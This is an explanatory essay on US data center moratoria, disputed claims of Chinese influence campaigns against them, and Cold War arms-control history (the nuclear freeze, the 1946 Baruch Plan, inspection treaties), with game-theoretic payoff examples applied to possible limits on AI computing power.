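The usual argument against these limits is that the United States is in an AI race with China and AI needs computing power, so every blocked data center helps China. In a letter his office published in *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), Republican Senator Tom Cotton calls America's advantage in AI vital to its military power and national security. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the American capacity due to open in 2028, so even a short delay there could noticeably affect the national total.

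Opponents of data centers reply that American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies only a small part, so the United States would enter a delay of some months with a large lead. They also argue that many blocked projects will move to another state. Gradient Flow adds that the race has no agreed finish line, so a company can always claim to be behind and ask for more.

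Critics of moratoria often say both that bans merely move data centers and that bans give China the lead in AI. Only one of these can be the main effect, unless the projects move abroad. If projects move from Ohio to Oklahoma, the United States loses little computing power, but the bans also do little to slow AI, which will disappoint opponents who wanted to slow it. The argument about China becomes much stronger if so many states ban data centers that developers go overseas, possibly to countries where residents have no say at all. Bans in a few towns and a pause in Texas are not close to causing that, but a national moratorium might be.

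### Did China stir up the opposition?

Some officials and investors say the opposition is not really American. In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said it was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". In June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centers, and Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate.

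The best-documented Chinese operation appears in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on June 10. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location. It concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X, probably fake, then posted these with links to real news stories.

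OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, and concluded that it had gained little authentic engagement. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations. OpenAI's finding of negligible influence is more credible because the company needs data centers and would benefit if the public blamed China for opposition to them.

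Later evidence shows more foreign activity but doesn't show that it had a greater effect. In August, X said that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 (0.1%) had posted on AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate. X's owner, Elon Musk, also builds data centers. The security company Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, or about four a day. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) describes the opposition as real and homegrown but warns that foreign amplification could disrupt projects. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that Alethea, when asked about this, said it had not tried to measure impact. It adds that most of Alethea's examples were reposts or translations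 of American journalism.

Independent researchers reached similar conclusions. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR that his group hadn't found much. The analytics company Graphika followed the subject on several platforms for a year and concluded that Americans were leading the conversation, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. Graphika did find Facebook pages that attacked data centers with AI-generated images. These pages were often run from Bangladesh, possibly just to make money.

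The claims about funding are harder to settle. In his letter, Cotton points to a network of American nonprofits funded by a Shanghai-based American and alleges that the money ultimately comes from the Chinese government. He also acknowledges that no organization in the network has been charged under the law on foreign agents. Masley, who is skeptical of the wider claim, accepts that groups in such a network have campaigned against data centers and helped to block them in one or two places. Those campaigns could matter for the projects involved, but they can't explain a national shift of opinion or 40 local votes.

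O'Leary went furthest, claiming to have "irrefutable" evidence that organizers in Utah were proxies for China and naming a local nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah. NPR found that the group's 2024 revenue was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to Richards.

Suspicion of a rival can help people in power dismiss distrust at home. Someone has to answer Box Elder County residents who think their officials ignored them, but if those residents are seen as working for China, they become a matter for the FBI. The same foreign posts can be used to justify a narrow response, such as removing the fake accounts, or a broad one that casts doubt on every opponent. Cotton did concede that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs. Ryan Fedasiuk of the conservative American Enterprise Institute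 considers Chinese propaganda against data centers a real problem, but he calls telling opponents that China paid for their views a "losing" political message, according to The Insider's Russian news report *В администрации Трампа объявили протесты против ИИ-дата-центров китайской пропагандой, не приведя доказательств*.

### The nuclear freeze

American politicians had made a similar accusation against an earlier mass movement. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt a mutual, verifiable freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982, after the campaign spread across the country, President Reagan said that foreign agents had helped instigate it. The FBI concluded in 1983 that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not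 control it.

Voters in Wisconsin endorsed the nuclear freeze in September 1982, and so did voters in eight of the nine states that held referendums that November. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution 278 to 149, but with an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House voted to fund the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

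The nuclear freeze was a verified mutual limit, so its supporters could answer the fear of falling behind by pointing out that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. Supporters of a local data center ban can't give that answer, because the ban doesn't bind anyone in China. But a county can stop a data center by itself by refusing a permit, while the freeze depended on the president and Moscow, and no state could stop a missile by referendum.

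Historians disagree about whether the freeze campaign influenced Reagan. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), argues that protest in the United States and Europe pushed his administration into arms control. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) emphasizes Reagan's own long-standing wish to eliminate nuclear weapons. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates his turn toward better relations to January 1984 and connects it to his alarm about accidental war, particularly after the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983.

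Reagan's convictions may explain why he wanted reductions, but they don't explain as well why an administration full of critics of arms control began talks in 1981 and 1982, when the protests were growing. Wittner's account is more persuasive for that period. It explains less about the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, because by then the campaign had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union.

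## Why do distrustful states ask for physical controls rather than promises?

A state that plans to cheat would make the same promise as one that plans to keep it, so a suspicious rival learns little from the promise alone. A physical control limits what a state can do, or lets others see what it is doing, whatever its intentions. Randall Forsberg, for example, called for a nuclear freeze that each side could verify.

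### The security dilemma

There is no world government to make states keep their agreements, so each has to look after its own safety. What makes one state safer often makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with the British navy. Britain depended on trade and needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could cut off the trade of any other country with a coast. Germany therefore had a reason to build warships even if Britain had no hostile plans. Britain also had reason to be alarmed, because Germany did build its fleet with Britain in mind.

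Infrastructure can have the same effect. A 1903 British army memorandum discussed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain and Russia both built one, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, so the memorandum favored building. Jervis points out that it left out the possibility that neither country would build.

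He argues that the dilemma is mildest when defense is easier than attack and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A line of forts protects a country without threatening its neighbors, because forts can't move. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the same weapons serve both purposes, which European leaders believed was the case before 1914. Under those conditions, a peaceful state buys the same arms as an aggressor, so its neighbors can't tell which it is.

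### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would leave both sides better off. One answer is that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem: states may be unable to credibly promise to keep a bargain, even one that both prefer to fighting.

Even a sincere promise to respect a limit may not last because, as Jervis notes, leaders can't bind their successors, and new opportunities may change their own minds. The problem is worse when power could shift quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this competition creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops AI far beyond human ability. That argument is stronger if leaders expect the winner's advantage to be decisive and lasting than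 if they expect to catch up.

Physical controls mainly give rivals time to respond before a country can cheat, since it may first have to move chips out of monitored buildings or build new factories. They don't remove the commitment problem, because a government can expel inspectors just as it can break its word. Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. States can still disagree about the order of the steps, as they did over the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy.

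### A pact in numbers

Suppose two rivals are considering a pact to stop building a dangerous technology. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both stop, 2 if both keep building, and 0 if it stops while the other secretly keeps building. If either refuses the pact, both keep building.

Let $p$ be the chance that the rival complies. Without inspection, a state that accepts the pact and keeps it can expect $4p$. Refusing is worth 2, so accepting is better only if $p > 1/2$. A state that puts the chance at 45% will refuse, although both sides would be better off if both kept the pact. If the rival makes the same calculation, both build, and each may take the other's decision as proof of bad intentions.

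Now add inspectors who catch a cheat in time with probability 0.8, after which both sides build. The state can expect

$$4p + (1-p)(0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0) = 1.6 + 2.4p,$$

which is more than 2 if $p > 1/6$. The state can now accept a pact with a rival that it thinks will probably cheat, because being cheated usually costs it much less.

But inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the pact. If they expose secrets worth 1, the state can expect only $0.6 + 2.4p$, and the threshold rises to $7/12$, or about 58%, which is higher than with no inspection at all. Inspection makes the pact harder to accept whenever the exposed secrets are worth more than 0.8. If they are worth 2 or more, the state gains nothing even from a rival that is certain to comply, because the pact adds only 2.

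These thresholds leave out the effect of inspection on the rival, which can be large. Suppose cheating undetected is worth 5 to the rival and complying is worth 4. Without inspection, it does better by cheating. With inspection, cheating is worth an average of $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.6$, so it does better by complying. Its chance of complying may then rise well above $7/12$, which would make inspection worth having despite the lost secrets. Under inspection, the rival would do better by cheating only if success were worth more than 12, as it might be to a government that expects the technology to give it lasting dominance.

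### Why states refuse inspectors

If inspection can deter cheating, fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a formal model to show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The parties wouldn't need to trust each other, because inspectors could watch closely enough to make cheating pointless.

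In practice, an inspector who looks for banned weapons at a base also learns how to attack the base. This is the transparency–security trade-off. If $\tau$ is the probability that monitoring detects forbidden arming, a deal with inspectors needs

$$\underline{\tau} \le \tau \le \overline{\tau}.$$

The lower limit is the least monitoring that deters the inspected state from cheating. The upper limit is the most the inspected state can allow before the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no level of inspection works. The inspecting state then has the commitment problem, because it can't credibly promise to ignore its rival's weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

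States can avoid the trade-off when they can verify compliance with their own spies or satellites. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. They never agreed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production and only close inspection could reveal whether they had. Britain resisted such inspection partly because it would show how far its military stocks had fallen. It feared that France would then stop trusting its guarantee against a German attack.

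Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a more extreme case. The government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman explain convincingly why an Iraq without such weapons still refused full inspection. Their conclusion that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off between transparency and security goes further than their evidence, because Iraq planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended and American leaders might have found other reasons to invade.

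### What accepting inspection reveals

A state can try to earn trust with a costly signal, an action an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to take. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

A state therefore cannot prove its honesty just by making a sacrifice. In the example without inspection, an honest state gains 2 from a working pact compared with mutual building, while a successful cheat gains 3, so the cheat would be willing to sacrifice more to be trusted. Inspection reverses this by reducing the average gain from cheating to 0.6. If inspectors also expose secrets worth 1, a state that means to cheat would do better to refuse the pact, while an honest state would still gain 1. Agreeing to inspection is then good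 evidence of honesty, but refusing is much weaker evidence of guilt, since an honest state with secrets worth more than 2 would also refuse.

Scholars dispute how often such signals work. Some argue that states must always assume the worst about each other, which would make signals nearly useless. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support, although the participants weren't risking their country's survival. Montgomery (2006) sets stricter conditions in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*. He argues that states can reveal peaceful motives safely only when others can tell offense from defense and neither has the advantage. If defense is much easier, everyone buys defensive weapons, including aggressors, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself from them.

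### Deny the rival, or bind both sides

Jervis writes that each state in this situation has an interest in having others "deprived of the power to defect", and would give up its own power to defect if the others were similarly restrained. A distrustful state may therefore demand that the technology be withheld from its rival, or that both sides accept limits under inspection, so that it no longer has to rely on the rival's word.

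Denial is attractive because its payoff doesn't depend on the rival's honesty. Suppose denial works with probability $q$, that building alone is worth 5, and that if denial fails, both sides build, which is worth 2. The denying state can then expect $5q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 3q$, which doesn't depend on $p$. If the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, an inspected pact that exposes no secrets is worth 2.8, and denial is better if its chance of success is above only about 27%. If the rival is sure to comply, the pact is worth 4, and denial is better only if it works more than two-thirds of the time.

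That calculation overstates the case for denial because it leaves out lost sales and retaliation and treats success as permanent. If the excluded country eventually builds its own supply, as Sastry and colleagues warn it may, both sides end up building, probably with less trust than before.

Denying a rival a technology is most promising when a few friendly suppliers control something the rival can't soon make for itself. Denial is also more attractive when inspections would expose a lot of sensitive information or catch little cheating. A mutual limit makes more sense when the rival can build the technology anyway and inspectors can detect cheating without learning much else.

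The threshold for a pact without inspection also depends on the stakes. If a cheated state can recover and ends up with 1 rather than 0, the threshold falls from $1/2$ to $1/3$. If the race itself is so dangerous that mutual building is worth only 1, the threshold falls to $1/4$. Someone who fears both China and losing control of AI can therefore rationally accept a pact that someone who fears only China would refuse.

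### Divided governments, misreadings and interests

Governments contain people who want different things, but the example treats each state as one person. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes how a Russian official who favored nuclear talks would have to overcome colleagues who wanted to save them as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders accepted inspectors after concluding that their military's secrecy mostly protected its own incompetence. A secret can thus be worth more to a state's military than to its political leaders. Changes of leadership make a rival's promises less reliable, but Vaynman argues in a later book that political uncertainty can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

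Leaders also misjudge $p$. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that a country which felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to show how governments treat any objection as proof of aggression when they think their own peaceful aims are obvious. The opposite mistake can be worse. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances, so they tried to reassure a state that wanted conquest.

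Suspicion is sometimes correct, and skeptics of arms control say treaties make it harder to act on. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a publication from an American think tank, argues that hostile states won't give up capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington overlooks violations to protect the negotiations. Overlooked violations are a serious problem for the example, which assumes that the cheated state responds every time inspectors catch one. If it responds only half the time, the useful detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the threshold rises from $1/6$ to $3/8$. That is still better than no inspection, provided no secrets leak. An analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones, so hostility doesn't rule out agreements.

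Some demands for control have little to do with safety. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes agreements that states seek for disarmament, for stability and for advantage, and finds that policymakers have often pursued several of these aims at once. Companies can also profit, a manufacturer from a ban on a foreign competitor's equipment and an arms maker from a rival country's buildup. One test of a proposed control is whether its supporters would accept the same rule for themselves, though this test can mislead. A freeze on AI computing power at present levels, for example, would bind everyone equally on paper while preserving the American lead.

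### Can anyone tell a military data center from a commercial one?

Almost every technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why states have limited missiles but not drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 military technologies and identified two properties that help explain the difference. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors will see beyond what they came to check.

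| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: fewest obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals possible with limited or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals possible with intrusive inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no deals |

They judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how people develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly it can be converted from civilian to military use. Data centers do badly on all four if the aim is to limit what they compute. The same chips can serve a bank or an air force. Developers train commercial and military models with similar methods. An army may keep some servers on a guarded base, but it can also rent them from a cloud company with thousands of other customers. An operator can convert machines to military use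 just by loading a different program. Integration is also very high, so an inspector who could see every job would also see customers' data, trade secrets and perhaps the weights of the most valuable models.

By this test, a limit on military AI inside commercial data centers belongs in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their study because a component can't be a weapon by itself. They expected most of the excluded technologies to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but cautioned that states may have left them unlimited because limits offered little benefit. If governments come to fear an AI race enough, they may see more benefit in limiting chips.

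A limit on the *amount* of computing power avoids much of the problem. Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch the production of fissile material, the fuel of a bomb, at a few large plants that work slowly. Turning that material into weapons is a small job that a state could do at many military bases. Counting chips and large data centers is like watching the plants. Identifying the purpose of each computation is more like searching the bases, unless technical checks can confirm that a state is obeying a limit without revealing everything else on the machines.

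A limit on quantity also restricts civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on tanks and other army vehicles easier to verify by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up cars and trucks. Barnett's proposal to ban AI training above a set size involves the same trade-off. A high ceiling would spare most businesses and mainly affect the few companies that train the largest models, but governments in a race most want to protect those companies.

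## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

The 1946 plan failed mainly because the United States would not give up its atomic bombs until international control was working, and Stalin would not stop building his own bomb or let foreigners inspect Soviet territory. Under the plan, an international authority would have run the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country. The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, added terms that made a Soviet refusal more likely, but softer terms would probably have failed too.

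### Ownership instead of inspection

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share the basic science of atomic energy with all countries, but said they would withhold industrial know-how until there were safeguards against its use for weapons. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations commission, and the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. On security matters the commission answered to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets had asked for this arrangement, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress.

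Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson's committee appointed a board of consultants to work out an American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the board. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, taught the other consultants the science and drafted most of what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

The consultants first considered a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to check compliance. They concluded that such inspection "holds no promise" of adequate security, according to Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The early steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are identical, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge how its owners intended to use the product. A government could also run the plant lawfully for years, then expel the inspectors and keep the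 material.

International ownership avoids the need to judge a country's intentions. If only an international body may mine uranium or make bomb-grade material, a country that does either is in violation, whatever its purpose. The proposed Atomic Development Authority would therefore own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, refine the ore and run the dangerous plants. It would also do weapons research, so that its staff would recognize new threats. Countries could still run power reactors with fuel from the Authority, under license and inspection. In its letter introducing the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee preferred such an agency to one with "merely police-like powers".

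The consultants also planned for the possibility that the system would break down. The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have plants too. Security would come from early warning and a roughly equal start in any new arms race.

The plan relied partly on an untested idea: "denaturing" reactor fuel by adding another isotope that would make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill and effort could remove the isotope. Other scientists objected, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project. On April 9, 1946, less than two weeks after publication, the State Department announced in a press release that Groves had already gathered a group of project scientists to assess the idea. Denaturing never worked as hoped. The consultants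 also left open whether the United States would destroy its existing bombs or hand them to the UN, probably on purpose, because supporters of international control disagreed about it.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch promised the Senate in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for a report other people had written, and picked mostly bankers as his advisers. The members of Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board declined to continue under him.

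On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the UNAEC that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His plan kept the Authority but left mining and refining to private companies. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to block it. The consultants had deliberately avoided addressing either enforcement or the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet raw materials.

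Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first and a system of control afterward.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium mines** | Authority owns or leases them | Private companies, under license or inspection | No international ownership |
| **Dangerous plants** | Authority runs them | Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
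| **Violations** | No penalties specified | Set penalties, no veto | Each country's own laws, veto stays |
| **First step** | Stages left to negotiation | Survey of Soviet resources | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed once control works | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch mistakenly made ending the veto his main issue. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, and no Security Council vote would stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. But Baruch had told the American public that ending the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

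The order of steps mattered more. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. If the United States then withdrew, it would keep its bombs and also know where the Soviet uranium was. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about governing later technologies, calls this a "hidden U.S. veto". The problem did not start with Baruch, since the consultants' plan also let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage.

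Gromyko's sequence would have exposed the United States instead. It would have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some, and Stalin's government would have been responsible for prosecuting its own violations. But the loss would have been smaller than it seemed, because the United States would still have known how to make more bombs and had only about seven at the end of 1946. One war plan from that January called for 196. American officials could hardly take the small stockpile into account, because its size was so secret that even Truman learned it only in 1947, and was shocked.

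In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in part. A committee of scientists from the UNAEC countries reported in October that it had no reason to think effective control was technologically impossible. It had deliberately ignored whether control was politically possible, and the Soviet member called its conclusions hypothetical because the information was incomplete. At the end of December the UNAEC approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions amounted to a refusal because the Security Council had to act next, and the Soviet Union could veto its decision. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

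### Inspectors, armies and spies

Soviet leaders had good reason to fear inspectors, who could locate nuclear sites for an American attack. While only the United States had the bomb, several American generals and well-known writers argued for a preventive war. Moscow also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN body. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought an international authority would "in reality" probably be American. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the transition to international control.

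The United States faced a closed Soviet state with a large army. The US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, and many officials regarded the bomb as a substitute for those troops. The United States therefore refused to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival, a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off.

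In February 1946, news reports revealed that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States, and support for international control fell among politicians and the public. Even some scientists became less supportive after hearing rumors that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. Groves may have leaked the spy story, and it certainly helped his side in a separate dispute over whether the military should control atomic energy at home. Historians disagree about how much the spying itself changed American policy toward Moscow.

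Congress eventually chose civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act, which it passed in July 1946 while the UNAEC was meeting. The act banned exchanging industrial know-how with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, despite secret wartime agreements to cooperate. A treaty would have overridden the act, so the Baruch Plan was still possible. But the act gave Moscow another reason to doubt the offer, because the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources at the start while American law kept the most useful information secret until Congress was satisfied. Oppenheimer and the other consultants had warned that releasing information too cautiously could prevent the Authority from ever coming into being.

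American public opinion didn't help the plan. In surveys from September 1945, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% expected other countries to build one soon. In October, 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% wanted international control through the Security Council. A promise was thus far more popular than a hard control, at least one run by the Council. These polls came before the spy stories, so many Americans opposed sharing the secret even without them.

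The polls also reflected many people's mistaken belief in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal or diplomats could give away. Scientists tried, with little success, to explain that the basic science was already public and that the hard part was the industrial effort.

### Bad terms, bad faith or an impasse?

Baruch's terms were bad, but they don't explain the failure by themselves. If he had presented the Acheson–Lilienthal Report unchanged, Moscow would have had no quarrel over punishment or the veto, but it would still have had to admit foreign managers to its mines and plants while the United States kept its bombs. The original plan was more intrusive than Baruch's in one respect, because the Authority would have owned the mines.

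There is more evidence of bad faith, though American officials differed in how seriously they meant the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed it could work. Truman was interested at first but gave up by mid-1946, after deciding that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Baruch and his team thought they had offered as much as the United States safely could. They preferred no deal, which would leave the United States dominant in atomic weapons, to a more generous one. The historian Shane Maddock presents the harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda.

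The Soviet side was no more sincere. Stalin committed himself fully to building a bomb after August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* includes papers from his personal archive, most of them about the last three months of 1946. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, these papers show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, watched the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Late recollections are often unreliable, but this one is more believable because it undercuts the proposal Gromyko himself had presented.

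Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policy would have made a difference. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945, the two powers had equal arsenals, or their leaders feared an arms race far more.

This is the most convincing explanation, mainly because one side had the bomb and the other didn't. Whichever country took the first big step would be exposed if the other then stopped. Jervis recommends dividing such a bargain into small steps, but that helps less when a step reveals a secret, which can't be taken back. We can't be sure that no terms could have worked, because neither government seriously tried to find a compromise, such as a halt to American bomb production during the Soviet survey. Given what is now known about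 Stalin, he would probably have refused that too.

American leaders also misjudged what they would lose if the plan failed. Groves usually told them that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. In 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case widely. Groves was relying on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the buying organization controlled 97% of world output. While American diplomats were preparing to offer shared control of uranium, Groves was trying to keep it from the Soviet Union, and his apparent success made a shared system seem less urgent.

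Better intelligence might have made Washington more willing to compromise, but Zaidi and Dafoe think credible information about Soviet progress could also have prompted an American attack. They count poor intelligence among the reasons the United States did not attack.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case with AI in mind. They see in both technologies rapid scientific progress, competition between states, uncertainty about the effects, and fear among influential people that the technology could threaten human existence. They find it "amazing" that international control got as far as it did, and conclude that governments may seriously consider radical proposals when a technology is frightening enough. But support for such proposals can disappear quickly, especially among officials who were never enthusiastic.

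Most of the differences they list between nuclear technology and AI make AI harder to control. Governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI and already use it throughout the economy. Countries can detect each other's nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, and controlling the nuclear supply chain seems to disrupt industry less than controlling the AI supply chain would. Additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a state. The negotiations also began after Hiroshima had shown the danger of nuclear weapons, and there may be no equally clear warning about AI.

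Other differences are more encouraging. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than Truman's and Stalin's had been, and that the powers knew more about each other. They also cautioned that 1946 is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

They compare nuclear technology with AI in general, so their doubts about the supply chain aren't specific to chips. The most direct lesson for hardware comes from denaturing, an unproven method that the consultants of 1946 relied on to separate dangerous uses from productive ones.

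## When have rivals accepted each other's inspectors?

Rivals have accepted inspectors mostly when there was something physical to count, agreed rules limited what else the inspectors could see, and relations were improving. In 1963 the Soviet Union still refused inspectors, so the superpowers banned only the nuclear tests that each could detect from outside. By 1988 it was allowing American inspectors to live at the gate of a missile factory.

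| Agreement | What it restricts | How states check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own instruments | Superpowers moved their tests underground |
| Nuclear safeguards, mainly since 1970 | Use of civilian nuclear material for bombs | Accounts, seals, cameras, international inspectors | Iraq hid a weapons program until 1991 |
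| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Each other's inspectors, some at factory gates | Both sides destroyed all declared missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | No inspection | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | International inspectors | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but some attacks followed |
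| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Each other's inspectors | Inspections stopped in 2020; the treaty expired in 2026 |

### The 1963 test ban

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one crew member's death. Scientists and doctors in St. Louis later asked parents for their children's baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them, a radioactive product of the explosions that reaches children through milk. Teeth from children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 as those from children born in 1950, according to *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* (UNC Gillings School of Global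 Public Health). The Missouri Encyclopedia gives a thirty-fold increase since 1951.

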